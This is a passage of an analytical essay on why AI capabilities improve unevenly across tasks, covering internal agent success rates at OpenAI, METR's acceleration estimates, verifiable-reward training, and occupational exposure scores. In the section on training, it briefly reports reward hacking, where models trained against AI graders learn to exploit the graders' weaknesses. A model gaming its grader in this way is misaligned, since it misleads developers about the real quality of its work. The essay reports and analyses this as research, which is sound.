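| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.8 |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 2.2 |

Success rose at a similar speed on shorter and longer tasks, as it did in the MIT ratings of office work. But it rose four to five times as fast as in those ratings, close to the gain of about 2.0 a year that METR's latest doubling time implies for software.

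However, OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, which could explain the whole increase. If agents always succeeded at 60% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones, an increase in the routine share of delegated tasks from 26% to 72% would raise the overall success rate from 23% to 46%. The figures could also understate progress. In September OpenAI reported that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, and tasks of the same length may also have become harder. To separate changes in the tasks from changes in the agents, OpenAI would have to give old and new models the same tasks.

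The kind of task mattered much more than its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the systems that run a finished model for users. The gap is 2.4 in log-odds, three times the gap between the best and worst job families in the MIT ratings. Task length is unlikely to explain it, because at the rate that success fell between the two length bands in October, the inference tasks would have to be about 40 times as long as the monitoring tasks to produce a gap this large.

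These two figures come from a single period, so they show that performance was uneven but not whether progress was. Agents may have improved equally fast at both kinds of task, or they may have mastered monitoring within a few months.

Agents that often fail alone can still be very useful with supervision. In the first half of 2026, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks on which agents succeeded. If that still held in October, when agents finished 35% of such tasks alone, they finished at least another 35% with help. Supervision may explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had built an "automated research intern", defined as a system that can do, under human direction, some well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of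 their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the agents.

### Tasks that call for judgment

Much of a researcher's value lies in choosing good questions and recognising good answers. METR's November update included some tasks that call on these skills. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On coding and optimisation tasks, by contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested.

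METR did find improvement in test design, rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar was lower than what METR's own staff would need. The ratings are also too coarse to compare with a gain in log-odds, so they don't show whether judgment is improving more slowly than coding. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

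A pass-or-fail standard can also make steady progress look sudden. METR's staff might see no useful designs for a long time and then many within a few months.

### Is AI research itself getting faster?

If agents do a growing share of AI research, AI companies should be improving their models faster. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

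The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI built by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

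METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Readers of the assessment disagree about how much it changes. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, agrees that progress has sped up, but grants that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump,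 at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore relies on models the public cannot use.

METR's conclusion is limited to "well-specified tasks", which matters for judging whether progress is even. Epoch AI likewise found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, and warned that it might not extend to other work. If the pace of progress on well-specified research tasks has doubled while judgment has kept improving at the earlier pace, the gap between them grows each year by what used to be a year's progress. Nobody has measured improvement in judgment well enough to know whether this is happening.

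In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress and said that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

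The 88% figure is compatible with a large speed-up because it counts the changes in which a person had some part, not the hours spent on them. If agents made 12% of changes alone and halved the human time on the rest, the same staff could produce about 2.3 times as many changes. Research would speed up by less, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and interpret the results.

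### Naam's critique of the benchmark charts

The writer and technologist Ramez Naam thinks internal data like OpenAI's and Google's discredit the best-known forecasts of AI progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares two kinds of time horizon at an 80% success rate. One comes from benchmarks, by converting the Epoch Capabilities Index to METR's scale. The other comes from the work that researchers inside OpenAI and Google gave to agents.

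For the same models, the benchmark horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, were 111 and 114 times as long as the internal ones. For the best models on 1 September, Naam's conversion gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's and implies internal horizons of only about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than in the forecasts, so the gap is widening.

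The largest ratios depend on the conversion. Naam's 26.7 hours is an 80% horizon, while METR's figure of up to 27 hours for public models, published in November, is a 50% horizon. Given the usual ratio between the two, METR's result implies an 80% horizon of about five and a half hours. That is about 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, a fifth of the ratio Naam reports for September.

The 80% horizon for this kind of work is also sensitive to small changes in success rates. In October, agents succeeded on 46% of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour tasks, so estimating an 80% horizon means extrapolating to much shorter tasks. Drawing a line through each month's two success rates puts the horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, which looks like the near-standstill that Naam describes. But if agents had succeeded on 15% of the longer tasks in March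 instead of 13%, the March horizon would have been about 6 minutes, and it would appear to have nearly tripled by October. The 50% horizon, estimated the same way, rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours.

Comparing success rates on tasks of the same length avoids most of this extrapolation. The next table uses a METR-style curve for a model with a 27-hour horizon, with the midpoint of each band as the task length.

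| Human time | Success expected from METR's curve | OpenAI's agents, October | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 88% | 46% | 2.1 |
| 4–8 hours | 79% | 35% | 2.0 |

Agents do much worse on OpenAI's internal work than the benchmark would lead a manager to expect, so Naam is right about the current level of performance. But the gap, about 2.0 in log-odds, is roughly what agents gained in a year, both on METR's tasks and inside OpenAI. So although the benchmark's time horizon is many times too long for the internal work, agents would reach that horizon there about a year later if recent rates continue. The two rates are similar, so there is no sign in these figures that the gap is growing.

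### Three objections and a difference in clocks

One of the three objections to the comparison that Naam's addendum addresses is that the Epoch index might not be the ideal measure. This objection has some merit, since the conversion accounts for much of the difference between ratios of 133 and 27. But it doesn't vindicate the benchmark charts, because the table above shows a large gap without using the index.

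Another possibility is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam had little Anthropic data to use and criticises the company for publishing less than OpenAI. METR's assessment doesn't settle this, because its public evidence covers benchmark scores, not success on the tasks that Anthropic's researchers delegate. Still, OpenAI and Google found similar internal horizons, so the general point would fail only if Anthropic were a large exception.

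The last objection is that some tasks may be impossible. METR designs its tasks to have a solution, but a researcher may ask an agent for something nobody could do, for instance because the necessary data doesn't exist. Such requests cap the success rate. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, agents would have succeeded on 54% and 41% of the possible ones in October, and the 80% horizon would double from about 16 minutes to 33. If more than 20% were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon on the full set. The objection considerably weakens the ratios at 80%, but an employer with a similar mix of tasks would still get the lower success rate.

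The two results may also differ in whose working time they use, and this may matter more than any of the other differences. METR times people who are new to the project. If it instead used the time needed by staff who know the code, its 27-hour horizon would shrink to between one and a half and five and a half hours, a range that includes OpenAI's 50% horizon of a little over two hours. If OpenAI estimated how long its own experienced researchers would need, the two results may describe nearly the same ability. Errors in METR's human times could also widen or narrow the gap, but errors of the size that ErnestScribbler considered are too small to explain it alone.

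Standards of success differ too. On the 18 real coding tasks in METR's *Research Update* (2025), agents often wrote code that worked but was hard to use without changes. If a researcher at OpenAI had to fix such code, the task would not have counted as a success without help, though the code might have passed an automatic test.

Naam's practical advice is therefore better supported than the claim about speed. A manager should not read "27 hours" as 27 hours of an experienced employee's work, and should expect AI to succeed less often on messy internal tasks than on tidy test tasks. But the records from OpenAI do not establish that AI is improving more slowly at real research than at benchmarks.

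### How far the results carry to other jobs

AI research is an unusually favourable occupation for AI. Most of its output is code, text or numbers, the work happens on computers, and the companies that train the models have a strong incentive to make them good at it. Researchers at these companies can also use models before the public can. Success rates at OpenAI in October 2026 may therefore be higher than those an accountant or architect would get from the best product on sale.

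In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year, more than almost any office worker earns. An outside firm would have to pay these prices, though OpenAI does not. A firm that bought less agent time would run fewer attempts and fewer agents in parallel, and might see smaller gains even from the same model.

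OpenAI also uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Because the figures cover a whole department, they are less useful for measuring what a scientist does, but perhaps more useful for comparison with other departments, where people also divide technical, clerical and managerial tasks among themselves.

The wide gaps between tasks in AI research are more likely to appear in other occupations than the fast pace of progress. If agents succeed at 79% of one task and 25% of another in a field their developers work in themselves, there is little reason to expect smaller gaps in occupations that developers know less well. Lawyers, editors and managers also have to decide which problem deserves attention and whether an argument is good, and models still trailed people on METR's closest equivalents in November 2026. AI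 performance on the office tasks in the MIT ratings improved less than a quarter as fast as on OpenAI's delegated tasks. The two studies scored success differently, but a forecaster who applied the research figures to office work in general would probably expect change several years too early.

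## Why some tasks improve faster than others

AI has improved fastest at work that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. Much of the reason is how developers train models. After pre-training, in which a language model learns from text, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. During 2025, reinforcement learning with automatically computed scores became a standard stage of training, according to a review by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that Willison (2025) quotes. If no program can compute a score, developers need a substitute, and the substitutes have been less reliable.

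### A training loop for code

The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described such a loop in detail. For programming problems, each round works roughly like this:

1. The training software picks 32 questions.
2. The model writes 16 different answers to each question.
3. A compiler runs each program against a set of test cases, and programs that pass earn a reward.
4. The software compares each answer with the other 15 answers to the same question.
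5. It adjusts the model's parameters so that better-than-average answers become more likely and worse ones less likely.

The comparison in step 4 uses this formula, where r is an answer's reward:

advantage = (r − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16

Suppose a model writes 16 programs for a problem, and each earns 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If four are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct program an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. DeepSeek-AI ran 10,400 rounds of training on mathematics, code and logic problems, about 5.3 million attempts in all, and the model's score on a 2024 mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

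If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, which depends on pre-training. DeepSeek-AI notes that its pre-training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, which helped the model produce plausible answers for reinforcement learning to select from. An occupation that leaves few written examples of its work is at a disadvantage even if its results are easy to check.

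### Where the loop breaks

AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse. Karpathy's *Verifiability* adds that it must be possible to reset the task and try again.

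Choosing a research direction fails most of these conditions. A model could easily write 16 proposals for what a laboratory should study next, but step 3 has no equivalent of the compiler. To score the proposals by their results, the laboratory would have to carry out all 16 projects. If each round took six months, 10,400 rounds would take 5,200 years. Having experts judge 5.3 million proposals for an hour each would instead take about 2,700 working years.

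The scores would also be noisy. A good idea can fail because someone ran the experiment badly, and experts often disagree about which ideas are good. Records of past projects only partly solve this, because they show how the chosen projects turned out but not how the rejected ones would have. This may help explain why METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful.

Plenty of ordinary work is somewhat hard to evaluate. Wei's example is a new diet, which takes seconds to propose and years to test. Toner's examples are business strategy, event planning and choosing summer camps for several children. Choosing camps isn't intellectually demanding, but there is no obvious way to score the result.

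But slow checking doesn't always block progress. DeepSeek-AI did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long, and its model was not much better at that work than its predecessor. AI agents have since become far better at software, so slow tests seem to have been a problem that developers could eventually manage, though a delay of years is much harder to overcome than a delay of minutes.

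When another AI scores the answers instead, a model can learn to exploit its grader's weaknesses, a problem known as reward hacking. DeepSeek-AI avoided AI graders for reasoning tasks for this reason, and used them for general requests only in the last 400 of the 1,700 rounds of its final training stage. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) showed the same problem in creative writing. When a model was trained against a fixed list of criteria, its training score climbed almost to the maximum, but its stories showed no consistent improvement over the original model's.

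### Context, bodies, opponents and markets

AI improves slowly at some tasks because it lacks the information it needs. A colleague of Toner's who manages research finances at Georgetown University works with several awkward computer systems and guidance that is sometimes out of date. She also has to know whom to ask for an exception and be on good enough terms with them to get it. A programmer's code, by contrast, is already text that an AI can read. A developer could collect the background for the finance job, but Toner expects that the result would work only for Georgetown, so the developer would have little reason to pay for it.

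AI can also fail at part of a task because it lacks access rather than knowledge. Mollick describes in One Useful Thing how researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which are thorough summaries of medical evidence. The work took two days instead of about 12 work-years, and the AI was more accurate than human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email study authors for unpublished data. These limits caused less than 1% of the errors, yet a person still had to deal with them. Giving the AI an email account and permission to use it might close such a gap almost at once, without a better model.

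Physical tasks are difficult to practise millions of times, and Wei thinks this slow iteration is why progress in the physical world has lagged so far behind the digital world. Simulation allows faster practice, but robots have done much better in simulated homes than in real ones. Progress is also uneven within physical work. Toner notes that machines can already mix and test certain new materials automatically, while her husband, a chemist, builds parts by hand, finds out why they don't work and builds new ones. She doubts that an AI without decades of such experience could advise him as well as a veteran scientist.

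In some jobs, other people are trying to make the AI fail. An AI that analyses data for a scientist faces no opponent, but one that handles customer service may face users who try to trick it into granting refunds. Toner thinks such attacks are already holding back the wide use of AI agents, and she notes that adversaries in military settings have a strong incentive to make the AI fail. A test in which everyone cooperates will overestimate how well AI does these tasks.

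Developers also choose which tasks to work on. Subjects with checkable answers attract more training effort, as Dubach notes in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, so a model can be excellent at code but give silly advice about whether to walk 50 metres to a car wash. Commercial value matters too. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Amazon, trained a model to give shopping advice. With only checkable rewards, 39% of its replies met their editorial standard. When they added grading criteria for each question, 65% did. Shopping advice has no single right answer, but Amazon has a commercial reason to improve it. Few developers have a similar reason to train a model on one university's finance systems.

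### Routine work and measurable work

In 2003, Autor and colleagues asked whether a programmer could write down the rules for a task. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the important question is now whether anyone can measure the result. They call a task measurable if people can reduce it to data and a score. Similarly, Karpathy says that older software automated what people could specify, while AI automates what they can verify.

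| Task | Routine? | Measurable? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up a ledger | Yes | Yes |
| Fixing a bug that has a test | No | Yes |
| Choosing a start-up to invest in | No | Only after years |

Almost all routine work is measurable, because a second person can follow the same rules and compare the answers. Much nonroutine work is also measurable, including some that takes years of education. Such work was hard to automate with older software because, as Polanyi observed, people know more than they can tell. This is less of an obstacle now, since a model can learn to fix bugs without anyone stating the rules.

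The two theories have nearly the same mathematical form. In the 2003 model, computing power is added to routine labour, and nonroutine labour multiplies the result. Catalini and colleagues define effective labour as:

L = N^(1−α) × (T + s × A)^α

N is human capacity for work that nobody can yet measure, and it depends on time and experience. T is human time on measurable work, A is the labour of AI agents, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of measurable work. The new term is s, the share of the agents' labour that people are able to verify. If agents do 1,000 hours' worth of work and s is 0.3, only 300 hours count. The 2003 model didn't need this term because a program that follows correct rules gives predictable results.

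Whether a task falls within that share depends on two costs:

cost to automate = H / (K × (P + F))

cost to verify = w × t / S

In the equation for the cost to automate, H is the complexity of what must be measured, K is computing power, P is public knowledge and F is a firm's private knowledge. In the equation for the cost to verify, w is the expert's wage, t is the time until the result is known and S is the expert's experience. t is a few milliseconds for a compiler error but can be years for an investment in a start-up. Doubling computing power halves the cost to automate but leaves the cost to verify unchanged. AI can therefore become cheap to use for tasks whose results nobody can afford to check, and Catalini and colleagues worry that firms will use it for those tasks anyway.

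Their verification equation counts the expert's wage for the whole waiting period, although an investor who waits five years for a result does other work in the meantime. They justify this by treating the wait as time during which the expert is liable for an undetected mistake. That makes sense for a bridge or a loan, but it probably overstates the cost when a result that arrives late is easy to read and a mistake does little harm.

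A bigger weakness is that the boundary between measurable and unmeasurable work can move to fit the evidence. If checking a task becomes automatic, Catalini and colleagues reclassify the check as measurable work. Any AI success at a supposedly unmeasurable task could then be explained by saying that the task had become measurable. To test the theory, someone would have to classify tasks before knowing how well AI does them.

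Catalini and colleagues expect firms to record more of what experts know and do, which will turn unmeasured work into training data. They therefore predict that gaps between tasks will appear in a certain order, and that many will close as measurement spreads.

### Does training on checkable tasks help elsewhere?

If training on mathematics also made models better at writing and advice, checkable tasks would improve first, but the rest would soon follow. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether gains carry over in this way. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same method and number of questions, varying only the type of question and the source of the reward. For open-ended questions, the reward came from a grader trained on human preferences.

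| Training | Mathematics | Code | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, automatic checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 64.2% |
| Chat, learned grader | 79.2% | 82.3% | 79.4% |

The last column shows how often another AI preferred the model's answers to those of an early version of GPT-4. Mathematics training greatly improved the model's answers to open-ended requests, but chat training improved them much more. Even a model of the same size that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many questions, all with checkable answers, scored only 65.0%. Chat training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, so the learned grader was the better choice for a model meant to do both.

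Zhang and colleagues found no benefit to legal, moral and narrative reasoning from mathematics training. Their model, which had already learned to follow instructions, averaged 56.4% on tests of these subjects before the training and 56.1% after. Their own method, which trains on written grading criteria, reached 62.7%, although its training questions did not target those subjects. Each figure comes from a single run.

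The different starting points may explain the conflict. Yin and colleagues began with a model that had only been pre-trained, and almost any practice at answering questions might make such a model more useful. If so, training on checkable answers gives a one-off boost to open-ended work, and models that already answer well have little left to gain.

Training on one kind of task can also improve or worsen performance on others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, gave the same mathematics training to two models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses each of its existing strategies. The strategies that work in mathematics become more common,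 which helps on tasks that need them and hurts performance on tasks that need others. On 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies the Qwen model used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. It also used some strategies that had not appeared in its earlier answers, so the training may have added a few.

Training a model on one skill may not improve even closely related ones. According to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models that learned to organise numbers into a search tree improved little at organising points in several dimensions, while direct training on the second task helped much more. They also improved little on the original problem when it was set in a realistic story. This is discouraging for office work, where problems are seldom neatly stated.

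All these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, which train on a much wider mix of tasks. They show that skill at checkable tasks doesn't spread automatically, but not how much it spreads in the largest models.

### The case that the gaps fill in

One reason to expect the gaps to close is that laboratories work on whatever is holding their systems back. Mollick calls such a problem a "reverse salient", the historian Thomas Hughes's term for a single problem that delays a whole system. His example is mathematics, at which AI improved rapidly once it became an obvious obstacle. The fact that a weakness has lasted for years is therefore poor evidence that it will last much longer, because laboratories may have only just started to work on it. Mollick expects little warning before such an obstacle is overcome.

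Models can also grade work that no program can check. Motwani and colleagues trained a model to write stories by having a copy of the original model compare pairs of them. The method relies on a good story being easier to recognise than to write. When a model chose the best of several of its own stories, its choice was usually better than a single attempt. To make the grader harder to exploit, the researchers added a new criterion every 100 rounds of training and gave it half the total weight. The story-writing model was still improving after 1,000 rounds, while earlier methods levelled off after a few hundred. People preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

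Zhang and colleagues instead write the expertise into the scoring criteria. An AI judge can easily check whether an explanation of why ice expands mentions hydrogen bonds, but it has trouble deciding whether the explanation is "scientifically accurate". With enough specific criteria, a task without a single right answer becomes nearly as easy to score as a mathematics problem.

### The case that they persist

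Writing criteria like these requires knowing what a good answer contains. Zhang and colleagues took theirs from stronger models' answers. That works for explaining ice but not for choosing a research direction, where nobody knows the right answer yet. Their method also helped less on tasks that relied more on facts. On Chinese legal questions, it raised scores by 12.6 points on open-ended writing tasks but only 3.2 on case analysis that depends heavily on legal knowledge. Better graders can improve reasoning and style, but they don't supply information that was missing from the training text.

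A model that grades itself has a different limit. Motwani and colleagues improved stories as judged by readers, who can form an opinion in minutes. A hiring decision or marketing plan may look excellent and still turn out badly, and a grader that has never been trained on the results can only reward proposals that look good. Motwani and colleagues say the gap between open-ended and checkable subjects has widened as developers have scaled up reinforcement learning.

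Some obstacles also have little to do with training. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but Mollick points out that clinical trials still need patients and time. He thinks each advance so far has left new places where people are needed. Toner likewise doubts that AI will arrive as a remote worker that firms can drop into a job. She expects firms that reorganise their work around uneven AI to gain an advantage well before any such worker arrives.

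On balance, the experiments suggest that gaps will close where developers can find a good grader and have a reason to look for one. Shopping advice, ordinary business writing and general health questions probably meet both conditions. Tasks that have slow results or depend on private context probably don't, and they may fall further behind even as average performance improves.

### What would separate the two cases

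To test whether AI improves faster at tasks whose results a program can check, researchers could choose one set of office tasks with checkable results and one without. They would have to keep the tasks secret from developers, who soon train models to do well on public ones. The same kinds of expert would then rate the work of each new generation of models on both sets, without knowing which model produced it.

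Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of the checkable tasks and 30% of the others, a gap of 2.2 in log-odds, and gains 1.5 a year on the checkable ones. After a year it would succeed on about 95% of them. The other set could develop in several ways:

| Yearly gain on uncheckable tasks | Success after one year | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 39% | 3.3 |
| 1.5 | 66% | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 84% | 1.2 |

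The first row would support the view that gaps persist, and the last row the view that they close. In the middle row, the uncheckable tasks would still reach any given success rate about a year and a half after the checkable ones, as before. They would not be catching up, even though the gap in success rates shrinks from 50 percentage points to 29.

The set of uncheckable tasks should include some that developers are known to train for and some that they almost certainly ignore. If both kinds improved at the same rate, general ability would be carrying over to weak areas. If only the first kind improved, AI's progress on a job would depend largely on whether a developer had chosen to work on that job.

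Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may make a model more jagged, while more or different pre-training data may make it smoother. Developers could test this now by measuring the jaggedness index of their own models before and after each stage of training, using tests on which scores still have room to rise. If the index rose consistently across models during reinforcement learning, spending more on that stage would widen the gaps in performance between tasks.

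## Which tasks AI could do and which it is used for

Having experts rate AI's work in every occupation would be slow and expensive, so most research on AI and jobs relies on two cheaper measures. Exposure is a judgement of which tasks AI could speed up, and adoption is how many people use it for those tasks. Both cover nearly all of the US economy, but neither requires anyone to look at the AI's output. The two measures give different results for many jobs, partly because people's use of AI depends on price, law and habit as well as on what it can do.

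### How exposure scores work

The most cited scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a study led by a team at OpenAI, which Eloundou, Manning and colleagues released in 2023 and published in *Science* in 2024. People and GPT-4 read the O*NET tasks and gave each task one of three ratings:

- No exposure: a language model would not let a worker do the task in half the time.
- Direct exposure: a language model alone would cut the time by at least half.
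- Exposure with added software: a language model alone would not cut the time by half, but software built on top of one would.

*AI Exposure Scores* (2026) explains that the time saving counts only if quality stays the same. Eloundou and colleagues then added up the ratings for each occupation in three ways, labelled α, β and ζ. For example, an occupation might have 20 tasks, of which five have direct exposure, eight are exposed only with added software and seven have no exposure.

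| Measure | Tasks counted | Calculation | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Direct only | 5 / 20 | 25% |
| β | Direct, plus half of those needing software | (5 + 4) / 20 | 45% |
| ζ | Direct, plus all of those needing software | (5 + 8) / 20 | 65% |

α is the right measure if nobody builds the extra software, and ζ is right if somebody builds all of it. β is a compromise, and very different occupations can have the same β. An occupation with nine direct tasks and no others that AI could speed up would have a β of 45%, as would an occupation with 18 tasks that need added software and no direct ones. Workers with nine direct tasks could save time with a chatbot straight away, while workers with 18 software-dependent tasks would have to wait for the software.

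Exposure also measures a share of tasks, not of working hours, which O*NET doesn't record. α would be 25% whether the five direct tasks took 10% or 50% of the working week, but halving their time would save 5% of the week in the first case and 25% in the second.

Eloundou and colleagues' best-known result is that about 80% of US workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected, and about 19% could have at least half affected. The ratings describe only possible time savings and do not forecast job losses.

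### Moving the threshold

The 50% rule treats a task on which AI saves 45% of the time the same as one on which it saves nothing. It also treats savings of 55% and 95% the same. If AI saves a share s of the time, output per hour rises by s / (1 − s), which is 122% when s is 55% and 1,900% when s is 95%.

Suppose that in the invented occupation, a language model alone would save at least half the time on five tasks, between a quarter and a half on three, and between 10% and 25% on four. Exposure is then 25% at a 50% threshold, 40% at a 25% threshold, and 60% at a 10% threshold, though the estimates of time saved are the same. Mertens and colleagues used a 10% threshold to choose tasks for their worker ratings, and 63% of O*NET tasks met it. A 10% saving may well be worthwhile, but it would seldom change who does the job. Anyone quoting an exposure figure therefore needs to state the threshold.

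The threshold also distorts change over time. Suppose AI's time savings rose by five percentage points a year on every task. A task at 46% would go from unexposed to exposed within a year, a task at 20% would stay unexposed for six years, and a task at 60% would stay exposed throughout. Even, gradual improvement would appear in the ratings as jumps on a few tasks at a time.

### Why one round of ratings cannot show a rate

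According to *AI Exposure Scores*, the ratings in *GPTs are GPTs* describe a language model of early 2023, and later users of the scores often drop the original warnings. Researchers still use the ratings in 2026 to sort occupations. Because the ratings cover which tasks AI of that period could speed up, they measure how uneven its abilities were across tasks, but not which tasks it has improved at fastest since then.

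Rating the tasks again with a newer AI model gives results that depend heavily on which model does the rating. Yin, Vu and Persico, in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three frontier models the standard rubric and identical tasks. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between the models, and their agreement was as low as 57%. Switching models could reverse the sign of an estimated effect on local employment. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, Yin reports that the share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14% to 51% across four models, including the original GPT-4. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that accountants, for example, were highly exposed according to Claude 4.5 but much less so according to Gemini 2.5.

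Claude 4.5, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 all date from 2025, so the differences between their exposure ratings reflect how each model interprets the rubric, not progress in AI. If researchers replaced GPT-4 with one of these models and found higher exposure, they couldn't tell whether AI had improved or the new model interpreted the rubric more generously.

A better design keeps the same judge and changes the AI it judges. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025) bases its score on written descriptions of successive stages of AI capability. A revised appendix from November 2026 explains how to add a new stage or use another rating model. If the judge stays the same, a change in a task's rating between stages would reflect the change in capability. The result would still depend on whether the descriptions matched what real models could do, which is harder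 to check than the rating.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported a survey in which about 9,700 Claude users estimated the share of their tasks AI could do entirely on its own now and in 12 months. Nearly six in ten chose a higher band for next year. People in highly exposed occupations, such as software engineering, expected about the same increase as people in less exposed ones, such as construction management, though from different starting points. Anthropic considers this consistent with a rising tide. It is weak evidence about the actual rate of progress, though, since people may simply add a similar amount to whatever they think AI can do today. The sample also overrepresents computing, which accounts for about 30% of respondents but 4% of US jobs.

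Different exposure scores can agree closely overall and still be unreliable about office work. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores tasks by how well AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, and gives zero to tasks it screens out as physical. Its scores have a correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 with β, depending on which model does the rating. Among the remaining tasks, the correlation falls to between 0.38 and 0.43. Most of the agreement comes from both scores rating physical tasks low. They agree much less about which desk tasks AI can speed up, and AI's ability is uneven across those tasks.

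### Exposure in 141 countries

An occupation's exposure matters more to a country where many people do that job. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, calculated national exposure as an average across occupations, weighted by employment:

national exposure = Σ(cⱼ × eⱼ) / Σcⱼ

Here cⱼ is the number of people in occupation group j and eⱼ is that group's exposure. For example, suppose office jobs have an exposure of 0.50 and all other jobs 0.15. A country with 60% of its workers in office jobs would score 0.36, and a country with 10% would score 0.185.

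The exposure scores came from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. Its researchers had 1,640 workers judge a sample of 2,861 tasks from Polish occupational data, had experts review the judgements, and trained a model to predict scores for the rest. Murugan and colleagues combined these scores with employment figures for 40 occupation groups in 141 countries. Luxembourg, which has a large finance industry, had the highest exposure at 0.37, and Burundi had the lowest at 0.14. Exposure in Europe and Central Asia was about 50% higher than in sub-Saharan Africa.

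Women were more exposed than men in 126 of the 138 countries with separate figures, because more of them work in office and sales jobs. India and Pakistan were among the exceptions, since more women there work in agriculture and household businesses. A country can also be exposed through the money its workers abroad send home. Tajikistan's own exposure is below average, but remittances from Russia equal 37% of its GDP, and counting Russia's exposure puts Tajikistan above average.

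The share of workers in white-collar jobs explains 91% of the variation in exposure between countries, so national exposure measures little more than how many people work at desks. Similarly, exposure scores agreed with each other mainly because they separated desk work from physical work. The method also gives an occupation the same exposure in every country, although a clerk in Burundi may do quite different tasks from a clerk in Luxembourg. China and Canada are excluded because their employment data were not detailed enough.

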